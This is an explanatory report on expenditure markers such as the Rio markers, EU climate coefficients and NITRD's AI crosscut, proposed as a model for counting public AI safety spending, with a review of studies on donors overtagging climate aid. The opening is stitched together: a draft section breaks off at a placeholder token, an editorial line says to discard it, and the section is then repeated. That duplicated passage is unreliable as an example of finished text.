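# Cross-cutting expenditure markers as a model for tagging AI safety spending

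## What is an expenditure marker, and why might AI safety spending need one?

An expenditure marker, or tag, is a label that a government or aid donor attaches to an item of spending to show that it serves a stated aim, whichever budget line it falls under. Markers suit aims that no single ministry is responsible for, such as limiting climate change or narrowing the gap between men and women, because the money for them is spread across transport, farming, health and foreign aid. A World Bank review of budget tagging covers tags for poverty reduction, gender equality, the international development goals and climate.

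This section draws mainly on three systems. Under the Rio markers, named after the environmental conventions of the 1992 Rio summit, aid donors score each project for aims such as climate and biodiversity and report the scores to the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the statistics on aid. The European Union counts its climate spending by multiplying the cost of each activity by 0, 40 or 100 percent, depending on the type of activity. Gender budgeting combines a score for aid projects, much like the Rio markers, with government statements on how budgets affect women and men. None of these systems was designed for AI, but public spending on AI safety is scattered in the same way as spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality.

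### How governments normally classify a budget

Governments sort the same spending in several ways at once. In PEFA's *Pillar Two*, part of an international framework for grading how well states manage public money, the top grade for classification goes to governments that sort their spending by administrative unit (who spends it), by economic type (wages, equipment, grants) and by function (what it is for). The standard list of functions is COFOG, the Classification of the Functions of Government, which the OECD developed and the United Nations publishes. It has three levels of detail, and an IMF_PLACEHOLDER

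The draft above broke off at a faulty source marker and should be discarded. The complete section follows.

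## What is an expenditure marker, and why might AI safety spending need one?

An expenditure marker, or tag, is a label that a government or aid donor attaches to an item of spending to show that it serves a stated aim, whichever budget line it falls under. Markers suit aims that no single ministry is responsible for, such as limiting climate change or narrowing the gap between men and women, because the money for them is spread across transport, farming, health and foreign aid. A World Bank review of budget tagging covers tags for poverty reduction, gender equality, the international development goals and climate.

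Three systems are most relevant here. Under the Rio markers, named after the environmental conventions of the 1992 Rio summit, aid donors score each project for aims such as climate and biodiversity and send the scores to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles aid statistics. The European Union counts 0, 40 or 100 percent of an activity's cost as climate spending, depending on the type of activity. Gender budgeting combines a score for aid projects, much like the Rio one, with government statements on how budgets affect women and men. Nobody designed these systems for AI, but public spending on AI safety is scattered in the same way as the spending they track.

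### How governments normally classify a budget

Governments sort the same spending in several ways at once. *Pillar Two*, part of PEFA's international framework for grading how well states manage public money, requires sorting by administrative unit (who spends it), economic type (wages, equipment, grants) and function (what it is for) to earn the top grade for classification. A sufficiently detailed list of programmes may replace the finer functional levels. The standard list of functions is the Classification of the Functions of Government (COFOG), which the OECD developed and the United Nations publishes. The IMF describes COFOG's broad divisions as corresponding to a government's main objectives, and the groups and classes below them as covering the means of reaching those objectives.

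Each of these schemes puts every euro in one category. A teacher's salary falls under the education ministry in the administrative scheme, wages in the economic one and education in the functional one. The categories therefore add up to total spending, and a citizen can find out how much the state spent last year on education or health, to use the examples from an IMF (2008) post.

The same rule hides any aim that isn't on the list. Suppose a ministry builds a railway partly to cut emissions. The railway counts as transport, and the totals don't show that it also serves climate policy. Adding a "climate" function would not help much, because moving the railway there would make the transport total too low.

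With a marker, the railway stays in the transport category at its full cost and also carries a climate label. It could carry a gender label too. Because the same spending can count under several markers, adding their totals doesn't give a meaningful sum.

### Label, coefficient and target

People discussing tagged spending often conflate a label for intent, a percentage that converts the label into an amount of money, and a target for the total.

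Development Initiatives' *Glossary of climate finance terms* defines a policy marker as a variable in the OECD's aid data that donors use to show, on a three-point scale, how far a project focuses on an issue. A score of 2 means that addressing the issue is the project's principal objective and fundamental to its design. A score of 1 means that it is a significant objective, explicitly stated but not the main reason for the project. A score of 0 means that someone examined the project and found that it does not target the issue. The scores describe a project's purpose and do not by themselves show how much it spends on the issue.

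The spending total depends on how much of each labelled project is counted, which can be the whole budget, a fixed percentage of it (the coefficient), or only the identifiable part that serves the aim (component costing). According to the OECD's *Climate and development finance FAQ* (2024), the climate-related figures that donors report through the Rio markers include whole projects, while the climate-specific figures they report to the UN climate convention use different methods. A government can therefore publish two different climate totals for the same aid, and both can be correct.

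Tagging can work without a target, meaning a promise about total spending. EU4Climate's training slides, *An introduction to Climate Budget Tagging (CBT)* (2021), divide the process into identifying relevant spending, measuring how relevant it is, and monitoring it, none of which requires a target. But once a government has promised a certain figure, the officials who assign the labels have a reason to apply them generously, and checks on the older systems have found overtagging.

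AI policy already has a spending target, though it covers AI research in general, not safety specifically. The US National Security Commission on AI proposed that federal spending on AI research reach $32 billion a year. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024), a think tank, put actual spending at roughly $3 billion. The gap is so wide that the counting method hardly affects whether spending meets the target, but it could decide the result if the target were closer to current spending.

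### Where AI safety money goes in a real budget

A working definition of AI safety research is research intended to understand, measure or reduce the harm that AI systems could cause through unintended behaviour or misuse. People in the field disagree about what counts.

The United States has unusually detailed figures for public AI research. Its Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) coordinates federal computing research and divides it into 12 areas. NITRD asks agencies to report each activity under the area "most specific to that activity". For instance, general methods for machine vision count as AI, but a robot that uses machine vision counts as robotics. The amounts below are the proposals for fiscal year 2026 in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

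A first example is a grant wholly for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. It belongs to the AI area, for which agencies proposed $1,834.0 million. The supplement mentions interpretability as one topic under the security and resilience of AI systems but gives no separate amount for it. The grant is entirely for safety, but it can't be identified within a total that is mostly for other things.

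A harder case is a project in which engineers build an inspection robot and spend a tenth of the budget testing how its learned control software behaves in unfamiliar conditions. The whole project goes under robotics and autonomous systems ($278.7 million). That area includes work on safety standards, but the supplement specifies that this means physical safety. A mechanical limit on a robot arm's force would qualify, though it has little to do with AI safety in the sense above.

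A computing facility that also hosts safety evaluations falls under computing infrastructure and applications ($1,429.8 million). The facility was not built for safety, and the evaluations may use only a few percent of its hours. Counting the whole facility would greatly overstate safety spending, but leaving out those hours would omit state-provided computing time, which can be a large part of what an evaluation costs.

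Some invented figures show how much the result depends on how the facility is treated. The last column applies the EU's percentages, which count 100 percent of spending scored 2, 40 percent of spending scored 1 and none of spending scored 0.

| Activity | Full cost (€m) | Part that serves safety (€m) | Score | Amount counted (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability grant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robotics project with testing | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
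| Computing facility with evaluations | 100 | 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 40 |
| Total | 112 | 5 | | 6 or 46 |

If an official scores the facility 0, the total is €6 million. That happens to be close to the true €5 million, but it overstates the robotics testing fourfold and omits the evaluations. If a colleague scores the facility 1, the total rises to €46 million, even though researchers have done no more safety work.

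### AI research already has something like a marker

NITRD faced the same difficulty with AI as a whole. A 2019 executive order required a standard way of accounting for federal AI research, and NITRD responded with two counts. "Core AI" is research whose main emphasis is AI, which agencies report in the AI area. "AI Crosscut" is the AI part of work whose main emphasis is something else. Crosscut money is still counted in full under its main area and also appears in a second table, which is very nearly how a marker works.

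For 2026, the crosscut is $988.8 million, in addition to $1,834.0 million of core AI. A count of the AI area alone would therefore miss about 35 percent of the AI research that agencies identified. The second table lists $26.3 million in robotics and $153.1 million in computing infrastructure, but has no equivalent figure for safety.

The supplement contains no method for calculating these fractions, but the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health are probably applying fixed percentages, or coefficients, at least for some years. The National Science Foundation has AI amounts in ten areas besides the AI one. Dividing each amount by the foundation's full budget for that area gives 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percent every time, allowing for rounding. For example, the AI share is half of robotics, 30 percent of data management and 20 percent of computing infrastructure. At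 the National Institutes of Health, the AI share of data management is 40.3 percent in 2024, 2025 and 2026, even though the proposed 2026 budget for that area is about two-fifths smaller than in 2025. Project-by-project review would be unlikely to produce such figures. The Department of Energy's shares vary more, so its staff may be using a different method.

Even with this system, the money is hard to trace. SCSP blamed the trouble it had tracing it in 2024 on the absence of "standardized, timely, and accurate reporting", and timeliness has not obviously improved. NITRD published the 2026 supplement in May 2026, a year after the president sent the budget to Congress and at least seven months into the fiscal year. Its 2026 figures are requests, not final spending.

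Differences in scope also make AI spending totals hard to compare. An earlier NITRD table put AI research in fiscal 2024 at just over $3.0 billion, while the 2026 supplement implies $3.9 billion for the same year. Excluding the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) lowers the newer figure to about $3.1 billion, so most of the difference probably comes from how much military research each table includes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts $20.4 billion in AI-related US public contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, a figure that is hard to reconcile with either table.

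Safety research would be harder to count than AI research, because US law defines AI but there is no agreed definition of safety research. Official wording also shifts. NITRD's list of areas for fiscal 2026 includes "ensuring safety and security" in its definition of AI research, whereas the supplement for the same year has "AI security and resilience" in its place. On its website, NITRD now calls the programme's AI working group the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group. An official who searched budget documents for the word "safety" could record a fall in spending when only the wording had changed.

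### Has anyone proposed a safety marker?

A web search in October 2026 found no proposal for a marker on AI safety spending. The search was narrow and did not cover OECD papers or news archives, where a proposal may well exist. It did find several related ideas.

One option is a separate budget category. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, for which the president requested $1.45 billion (NNI, 2026), reports its spending by area. *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) lists "responsible development of nanotechnology" among the areas. This is a useful precedent because it shows that agencies can report on the responsible handling of a technology year after year. But each dollar can be counted in only one category, so an equivalent for AI would include the interpretability grant and most likely miss the robot tests and the computing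 time.

ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a 25 percent tax credit for companies' spending on AI security research and responsible development in eight areas. The credit would apply only to spending above the previous year's level. Tax officials would need rules on which spending qualifies and a baseline to compare it with, and a marker for public spending would need much the same rules.

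The closest proposal on public funding is Kraprayoon's (2025) *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Kraprayoon wants the White House science office and the National Science Foundation to define priorities for AI assurance and security research, and suggests that agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to it, but does not propose a marker. Under the 2026 proposals, that share would be $92 million to $183 million if "AI research funds" means core AI, or $141 million to $282 million if it includes the crosscut. There is no figure for what agencies already spend on such research, so Congress would have no baseline for checking that the money had moved.

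OECD guidance on green budget tagging advises governments to decide what problem a tag should solve before introducing it. For AI safety, that missing baseline could reasonably be the problem to solve.

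## How does an aid project get a Rio marker score?

The three Rio conventions cover climate change, biological diversity and desertification. The developed countries that joined them promised to help poorer countries put them into practice, and had to report on that help. The OECD's Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a group of more than 30 aid donors, created the Rio markers to help its members find the relevant projects in their own records.

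The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) is the current handbook for the people who assign the scores, and it explains the DAC's official reporting directives. Donors first used markers for climate change, biodiversity and desertification in surveys that began in 1999–2000. The DAC added them to its annual data collection in 2004 as a trial and made them permanent in 2008. The early climate marker mostly covered mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air), but it also covered some adaptation projects, which help people and ecosystems cope with a changing climate. In 2009 the DAC introduced a separate adaptation marker and renamed the older one. Donors first applied the new marker to 2010 spending, according to the OECD's *Revised instructions for reporting on the climate Rio markers* (2015).

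DAC members must score their official development assistance (grants and loans on generous terms) and their guarantees, equity stakes and similar support for private companies. Scoring is voluntary for other official funding. The markers don't apply to general budget support, administrative costs or the cost of hosting refugees in the donor country. Donors also don't score core contributions to bodies such as the World Bank. Two donors might score the same institution differently, so the DAC relies on the institution to report on its own spending.

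### From project file to score

The donor's own staff score each project from its written documents. They first screen the project to see whether the marker could apply. If nobody examines it, the field stays empty, because a 0 would wrongly imply that someone had checked and found nothing relevant.

Next they compare the project with the marker's definition. A mitigation project must help stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, either by limiting emissions or by strengthening "sinks" such as forests, which absorb these gases. An adaptation project must aim to make people or nature less vulnerable to the current and expected effects of climate change.

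The eligibility criteria are stricter for adaptation than for mitigation. A mitigation project qualifies if it does any one of four things: limits emissions, protects or enlarges sinks, builds climate concerns into the recipient country's policies and institutions, or helps that country meet its obligations under the climate convention and the Paris Agreement. An adaptation project must explicitly state its adaptation aim in its documents and also contain specific measures to achieve it. Most successful development projects leave people better able to withstand a drought or a flood, so under a looser rule a large part of the aid budget could qualify as adaptation.

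For adaptation, and especially for a score of 2, the OECD also recommends three steps as non-binding "best practice". The project's designers should describe the local climate risks using solid evidence, state how they intend to address them, and show a direct link between those risks and what the project will do.

Because scoring relies on documents, otherwise identical projects can score differently. One example in the handbook is a project to help a health service cope with diseases that spread through water and insects. It can carry the adaptation marker if its designers wrote that climate change is making these diseases more common, but not if they planned the same work without mentioning climate change. The marker records what the donor set out to do rather than what the project later achieves. Vague references to "increased resilience" are still insufficient, according to EU guidance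 on Capacity4dev, the European Commission's website for aid staff.

Staff can then consult an indicative table, which lists the likely scores for each sector, with the most likely first, and explains them with examples. In the OECD's 2015 version, a new road scores 0 for mitigation even if it shortens journeys, because new roads generate more traffic, but it can score 1 if it includes bicycle and bus lanes. A waste site scores 2 if it captures methane and uses it for energy, 1 if it only burns the gas off, and 0 if it lets the gas escape. The waste scores fit awkwardly with the rule about purpose, because they depend on how much gas a project stops, not why the donor funded it. The table is guidance, so donors may depart from it if the project meets the definition and criteria.

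The last step is to choose between 2, 1 and 0. If none of the project's stated aims meets the criteria, the score is 0. If one does, staff ask whether the donor would have undertaken the project without that aim. The score is 1 (significant) if so and 2 (principal) if not. A hospital with energy-efficient buildings scores 1 for mitigation in the 2015 table, presumably because patients needed a hospital anyway. A national plan for low-carbon growth scores 2 because there would be nothing to fund without the climate aim.

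The question is hypothetical, so staff have to guess what their own ministry would have done. To help, the OECD lists signs that point to each score. A 1 is more likely if the aim shaped the project's design, if some activities specifically serve it, and if the donor tracks progress towards it with indicators (which the OECD encourages but does not require). A 0 is more likely if the project only avoids doing harm, complies with local environmental law or uses common-sense technology. Examples of efforts too small to count include putting plants on a school's roof during a refit.

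### A reservoir project

The OECD's *Increasing transparency between climate and development finance* (2024) lists a project called "Développement agricole et rural autour des lacs collinaires", or farm and rural development around hillside reservoirs. The donor committed $6.7 million and gave the project a 2 for adaptation and a 0 for mitigation. The OECD doesn't explain the scores, so the steps below are a reconstruction.

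Small reservoirs store rain that would otherwise run off, so farms can use it during dry spells. The project therefore fits the definition of adaptation if climate change is making the area drier or its rainfall less reliable. To meet the eligibility criteria, the project documents would have to state that adaptation is an aim and describe measures that serve it, such as dams or irrigation works.

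The closest guidance in the OECD's 2015 table is on water supply. Where climate change is likely to worsen water shortages, a rainwater project can score 2 if climate is its main objective, or 1 if it has another main objective but its designers took climate into account. Where the link to climate change is weak, donors shouldn't use the adaptation marker. Scoring these reservoirs 2 therefore implies that the donor would not have paid for them without the threat from climate change.

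Nothing in the title suggests this, and the same words could describe an ordinary rural development scheme with a score of 1 or 0. The mitigation score is easier to understand, because storing water does not cut emissions. The project might have scored 1 if it had included solar-powered pumps.

### What has changed since 2015

The basic system is the same, but a score of 2, which marks a principal objective, now looks harder to justify. In 2015 the OECD's test for a 2 was whether the donor would have funded the project "(or designed that way)" without the aim. In its example, a conventional power project redesigned around renewable energy and energy savings could score 2 as a whole. The test in the 2026 handbook refers only to funding, so a project that the donor would have designed differently without the aim is now more likely to score 1.

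Even after the change, the OECD defines a principal objective as one fundamental to a project's design or motivation, so a donor could probably defend either score for the power project.

The DAC has also dropped the rule, in its 2015 instructions, that any activity arising from a country's national plan for carrying out a Rio convention automatically scored 2 (principal). Direct support for a convention is now one of several signs that a 2 may be right. The list of signs for a 0 is also new, and should make it harder to give a project a higher score just for obeying the law.

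Fossil fuels get stricter treatment too. In 2015, OECD staff suggested reporting climate-related support for high-efficiency coal plants separately from the main totals. Under the current table, donors should not give mitigation scores to the most carbon-intensive activities, such as fossil-fuel power and oil and gas extraction, even if they come with emission cuts.

The table has grown more detailed and moved online. The DAC approved the table's climate section in 2024 and its desertification section in 2025, and expected to approve the biodiversity section in 2026. The OECD also checks the scores against each project's title and description, partly with automated tools and AI models, and sends projects back to the donor if the link to the environment is unclear. It might well query the reservoir project if the project's description gives no more detail than its title.

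### One project, several markers

A forestry project can store carbon, protect rare species, reduce flooding and stop soil from turning to desert. If its documents state all of these aims, it can carry all four Rio markers, as well as others such as the gender equality marker. Useful side effects don't justify an extra marker. A project can score 2 on two Rio markers, but the donor needs a clear justification, because the scores imply that the project would not exist without both aims.

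The OECD database does allow donors to divide a project between sectors. They can assign up to ten sector codes, with percentages that add up to 100. Markers have no such percentages, so each one applies to the whole project. To avoid counting projects twice in a combined total, the OECD subtracts the overlap:

climate total = adaptation total + mitigation total − projects with both markers

The OECD's 2024 list also includes two other projects besides the reservoirs. The donor of a $7.0 million infrastructure programme in Indonesia scored it 1 for both mitigation and adaptation. A $19.9 million energy reform programme in Tanzania has a 2 for mitigation and a 1 for adaptation. All three projects count towards adaptation, which totals $33.6 million, but only the Indonesian and Tanzanian programmes count towards mitigation, which totals $26.9 million. Adding the two totals gives $60.5 million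 because it counts those two programmes twice. Subtracting their $26.9 million once leaves $33.6 million, the actual cost of the three projects.

In its 2015 instructions, the OECD calls the full cost of all projects scored 2 or 1 the "total" or "upper bound" of environment-related finance. It is an upper bound because it includes the whole cost of projects in which climate was a secondary aim. But it is an upper bound only for projects scored 2 or 1, because it leaves out climate work inside projects with a 0 or an empty field.

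### Turning scores into money

The DAC designed the scores to show how far donors were building environmental aims into their aid, and the OECD still calls them "descriptive rather than strictly quantitative". But the UN climate convention requires donors to report amounts of money, and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose how to calculate them as long as it explains its method. Most donors already had the scores, so they used them to calculate the amounts.

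The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) covers the methods that donors used for their 2021 and 2022 data. Of the 30 that replied, 26 started from the Rio markers, and 20 of these mainly applied fixed coefficients. For a score of 2, 19 of the 20 count the full cost, while Switzerland counts 85 percent. They differ much more over a score of 1:

| Share counted for a score of 1 | Donors |
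|---|---|
| 30% | Canada, New Zealand |
| 40% | EU, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden |
| 50% | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Spain, Switzerland |
| 100% | Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia |

These shares apply to projects with one climate marker, with some exceptions. New Zealand, for instance, uses 50 percent for adaptation in disaster-risk projects. If a project has both climate markers, most donors apply the coefficient for the higher score. Germany is listed at 100 percent for all such projects, so a second score of 1 apparently doubles the amount Germany counts.

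If one donor had paid for the three projects above and spent all the money in a single year, its climate total would depend on whether it followed Canada's convention or Poland's.

| Project | Mitigation score | Adaptation score | Full cost ($m) | Canada's convention ($m) | Poland's convention ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside reservoirs | 0 | 2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Indonesia infrastructure | 1 | 1 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 |
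| Tanzania energy reform | 2 | 1 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Total | | | 33.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

The gap is fairly small because two of the three projects score 2. If staff had given the Tanzanian programme a 1 for mitigation, the total would be only $14.8 million under Canada's convention but still $33.6 million under Poland's. Poland's total depends only on whether each project scores above 0, while Canada's also depends on whether it scores 1 or 2, and therefore on somebody's guess about what the donor would otherwise have done.

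The €10 million robotics project from the opening section includes €1 million of safety testing. With a score of 1, it would add €3 million to a safety total under Canada's convention and €10 million under Poland's.

Donors also differ in when they report money. Twelve of the donors in the 2024 survey report it when they pay it out and six when they commit it. Seven use another basis, usually a mixture, and the rest did not answer. Two countries with identical projects and coefficients could therefore publish different figures for the same year.

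These practices are long-standing. In the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2022), 20 of 23 respondents based their reports to the UN environmental conventions on the Rio markers, and 18 used fixed coefficients. Late replies from France and the United Kingdom raised the number using the markers to 22 of 25 in the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2023), though France used them only for its biodiversity reports. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* mistakenly gives 18 of 23 as the number of respondents to the 2022 survey that based their UN climate reports on the markers.

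Nobody seems to have established the right coefficient. In 2015 the OECD noted that there was no common standard and "limited transparency as to the evidence base" for the shares donors had chosen. Some evidence comes from donors that assess projects one by one. In the OECD's 2024 survey, Finland's most common share for a score of 1 was 20 percent for adaptation and 10 percent for mitigation. Belgium's most common values were between 10 and 30 percent. The Netherlands normally counts 40 percent, but when its staff individually assessed some larger programmes with a score of 1, they arrived at shares of 1 to 27 percent.

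Unlike most donors, France's development agency first estimates the climate share of a project and then derives the score from it. A share of 5 to just under 50 percent becomes a 1, and a share of 50 percent or more becomes a 2. The most common shares for a score of 1 were 22 percent for adaptation and 23 percent for mitigation.

All of these figures are below the 40 or 50 percent that most donors with fixed coefficients use. They are weak evidence, because the most common value is not an average, the Dutch staff reviewed only a selection of programmes, and the French method caps projects with a score of 1 at 50 percent. Even so, 40 percent is probably too high for a typical one.

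Multilateral development banks avoid the problem by using component costing. The OECD database lists $61.2 million for a transport project in the Indian state of Meghalaya. According to the OECD, the World Bank identified 2 percent of that money as mitigation and 6 percent as adaptation, or $4.9 million in all. A donor that gave the same project a score of 1 and applied a 40 percent coefficient would have reported $24.5 million.

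## How often do donors score their own projects wrongly?

Researchers who checked donors' scores concluded that between a fifth and three quarters of the projects labelled as climate aid were scored too high. The estimates vary mainly because the researchers used different sources. Those who relied on the OECD's public database, which may give only a project's title and a sentence or two of description, rejected most of the scores. Teams that read project documents and interviewed people close to the projects rejected far fewer, but still thought donors had overstated their climate aid by about 40 percent.

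Researchers check donors' scores by taking projects scored 1 or 2, applying the marker's definition again and counting how many deserve a lower score. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) did this for the original climate marker in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment*, and a journal version followed in 2011. Junghans and Harmeling checked the first data on the adaptation marker for Germanwatch, a German environmental organisation. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) checked every entry for a later year by hand in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*. Hattle, Roy and colleagues (2021) compiled reviews by local organisations in six countries for the aid charity CARE in *Climate Adaptation Finance*. In *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) trained a language model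 to imitate the hand-scoring so that they could cover far more projects.

| Study | Projects checked | What the judges read | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelowa and Michaelowa | 10,414 with the climate marker, 1995–2008 | Public descriptions (keyword search, then by hand) | 31%, and a further 28% unclear |
| Germanwatch | 6,107 with the adaptation marker, 2010 | Public descriptions (keyword search, then by hand) | 65% |
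| Weikmans and colleagues | 5,200 with the adaptation marker, 2012 | Public descriptions (all by hand) | 66%, and a further 8% unclear |
| Hattle and colleagues, corrected | 111 adaptation projects, 2013–17 | Project documents and local knowledge | 41% of the money |
| Borst and colleagues | 46,280 with the adaptation marker, 2010–19 | Public descriptions (language model) | 75%, or 32% after a correction |

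### What the public descriptions show

Some of the scores are hard to defend. Michaelowa and Michaelowa studied a marker meant for projects that cut greenhouse gas emissions, but donors had applied it to tobacco control, savannah elephant vocalisation, a "Love movie festival" and a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

The pair searched for projects by keyword, taking the mitigation keywords from the project types in the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that credits projects for cutting emissions. The search produced tens of thousands of possible matches, most of which they discarded after reading them. They then checked 8,854 projects that had a marker but were missing from their list, so that no project would fail only because the search had missed it. They also accepted adaptation projects, although the official definition covered only mitigation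 at the time. By this generous standard, 41 percent of the marked projects clearly qualified. Counting only mitigation projects would have lowered the figure to 27 percent.

The Germanwatch figure is less reliable. According to Weikmans and colleagues, Junghans and Harmeling searched for 49 keywords and read only the projects that contained at least one. The 45 percent of projects without a keyword failed automatically, and they make up more than two thirds of all failures. A genuine adaptation project could therefore fail because its description used none of the keywords.

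Weikmans and colleagues avoided this problem by reading every title and description. Donors had given 1,393 projects a 2 (principal objective) and 3,807 a 1 (significant objective). The researchers gave 874 a 2 and only 443 a 1. They could not judge 439, and the remaining 3,444 had no explicit adaptation aim. One project they rejected was the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue.

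Donors' scores were slightly less accurate when measured by money than by number of projects. Of the $10.1 billion that donors labelled, only $2.35 billion was judged to be labelled correctly. The ten largest projects accounted for $1.8 billion, and eight of them were scored too high. Every donor except Canada overtagged more than half of its projects, though this count includes projects whose descriptions were too vague to judge. The United States is missing from the comparison because it didn't score any projects that year.

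Weikmans and colleagues also sorted projects by their actual purpose, and the percentages imply that they included only the projects they had rejected as adaptation. About 56 percent had an environmental purpose other than adaptation, 14 percent aimed to cut emissions, and 28 percent had no link to climate or the environment. Officials therefore seem to have confused adaptation with other green aims more often than they labelled unrelated projects as adaptation.

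### Is the score wrong, or is the description too short?

According to Weikmans and colleagues, OECD staff replied to Michaelowa and Michaelowa in 2010 that the person who scored a project may have had the whole file, while an outsider has two lines of text, so a missing word doesn't prove that the project lacked that aim. The staff also objected to treating a project worth a few thousand dollars the same as one worth $100 million, and to including years when scoring was still voluntary. Later researchers addressed these last two objections by adding up the money instead of counting projects and by using newer data, and failure rates stayed high, but the objection about short descriptions is harder to answer.

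Weikmans and colleagues point to the OECD's rule that a project's documents must state the adaptation aim explicitly. They argue that a project could therefore be treated as a 0 if its description in the database doesn't mention adaptation. This is only partly convincing, because the rule refers to the project's documents, and the database entry is only a very short extract from them. But they also note that in some countries the official who assigns the score works in the foreign ministry and has no more information than the database contains, so the donor's score is also a guess.

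The OECD's staff conceded part of the criticism in 2013, when they reviewed the descriptions of adaptation projects from 2010 and 2011. The descriptions generally supported the score for projects marked 2, but for those marked 1 they "seldom made the adaptation objective explicit".

Borst and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a direct test, because they had two judgements of the same projects. They trained their model on 4,757 projects that Weikmans and colleagues had scored by hand, and it reproduced the hand-assigned score about 90 percent of the time. Then they ran it on 117 other projects that experts for CARE had scored again using detailed project information. The model classed 54 percent as overtagged, while the experts classed 22 percent that way. (The exact percentages fit 133 database entries better than 117, so some projects probably had more than one.)

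Better information probably explains much of this gap, but not necessarily all of it. The CARE experts may have been more lenient than Weikmans and colleagues, and the model also makes mistakes. It does worst on projects that deserve a 1, scoring about 60 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 94 for projects that deserve a 0 and 87 for those that deserve a 2.

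Borst and colleagues used the gap to correct their estimate for a larger set of projects from France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They derive the correction from Bayes' theorem, but it amounts to a simple ratio:

corrected share = share the model flags × (experts' rate ÷ model's rate in the small sample)

They put the ratio at 0.43 after allowing for the small sample. The model flagged 75 percent of the larger set, so the corrected share is 32 percent, with a plausible range of 20 to 48 percent. This is probably the best available estimate of how many scores are too high. It depends on better information clearing the same proportion of projects everywhere, and projects in CARE's six countries may not be typical.

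The model also agreed with donors more often when project descriptions were longer. Japan's descriptions are typically 78 characters long, compared with 315 for the other four donors, so their brevity may explain some of Japan's high failure rate. Descriptions also grew by about half between 2010 and 2019, so a donor could appear to have become more accurate only because its staff wrote more.

Other language models have the same problem. ClimateFinanceBERT, which Toetzke and colleagues built in 2022, also works from project titles and descriptions. Borst and colleagues describe it as first sorting aid projects by whether they concern adaptation, mitigation or the environment, then dividing the relevant ones into ten categories.

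### When careful readers disagree

Even with the full file, two careful people may give a project different scores. Donner and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring and tracking the flow of climate change adaptation aid*, argue that no clear definition separates adaptation from ordinary development aid. They studied aid to the Pacific islands and found that explicit adaptation had grown to only 3 or 4 percent of it. They needed three scenarios when they tried to count "implicit" adaptation, which a blog post on the study, *How do we determine what counts as "climate" aid*, calls "nebulous and hard to define".

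The strongest evidence of vague criteria comes from the OECD's 2013 review. Several donors had paid into the same international fund or programme, and some scored their contribution 2 while others scored it 1. Since the fund's purpose was the same in each case, either some donors were wrong or the criteria allowed both scores.

The instructions could also be confusing. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that the official definition of the original marker covered only mitigation, but that the OECD's explanation of the individual scores referred to adaptation, apparently by mistake. In their statistical results, adaptation projects were more likely to carry the marker than projects with no link to climate. They take this as a sign that many officials misunderstood the marker's purpose.

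A World Bank project in Ethiopia shows why adaptation is difficult to separate from other aid. The bank provided $600 million for a programme that mostly gives food or cash to people who can't reliably feed themselves, partly in return for work on roads, schools and land restoration. It reported $313 million as adaptation. Hattle and colleagues accepted $206 million, reasoning that cash helps a family through a drought but doesn't make its farm less vulnerable to the next one. That is reasonable, but someone could equally argue that a family with savings and livestock left after a drought is better prepared for another.

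Nobody knows how much of the measured error is disagreement of this kind. Weikmans and colleagues had resources for only one round of scoring, so they couldn't report how often two of their own readers would have disagreed.

### Counting the whole project when only part qualifies

A donor can score a project correctly and still overstate the spending by counting too much of the project's cost. The CARE reviews are the main evidence of this. The local teams rated each project using much the same three steps that the OECD recommends for adaptation scores. They used these ratings to estimate what share of the cost was for adaptation, then compared it with what the donor had reported.

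In the original version of the study, donors reported $6.2 billion, and the teams considered $2.6 billion of it excessive. Nine large projects funded by Japan and the World Bank accounted for about two thirds of the excess.

The largest single overstatement that Hattle and colleagues describe concerns a World Bank project to rebuild houses in Nepal after the 2015 earthquakes. The bank committed $500 million and reported $428 million, or 86 percent, as climate adaptation. The new houses were meant to withstand floods and landslides as well as earthquakes, so some of the cost qualifies. But the bank's figure would imply spending about $500 on rebuilding each house and $3,000 on protecting it from climate hazards. The reviewers put the adaptation share at about $100 million.

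Japan overstated its adaptation finance because it counted the full cost of every project scored 1 or 2. Hattle and colleagues calculate that counting only 40 percent of the cost of projects scored 1 would have cut Japan's reported adaptation finance to the six countries by $1.5 billion over five years. Japan has since switched to 50 percent.

Component costing should protect the development banks from this problem, but Hattle and colleagues judged that the banks had overstated their adaptation finance by just under $1 billion, or about 35 percent of what they reported. The figure for all other donors was higher, at 49 percent, but Japan was responsible for most of that. Without Japan and a French project that CARE later withdrew, the other donors' figure falls to about 16 percent, less than half the banks' figure.

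More recent evidence on the banks is similar. Oxfam's *Unaccountable Adaptation* covers 15 projects that made up 43 percent of the adaptation finance the Asian Development Bank reported for 2021 and 2022. Oxfam estimated that the bank may have overstated the amounts by 44 percent on average. Component costing helps only if whoever does it is strict about which components qualify, and outsiders can rarely check. According to Hattle and colleagues, the banks publish their project documents and adaptation totals but not the calculations that connect them.

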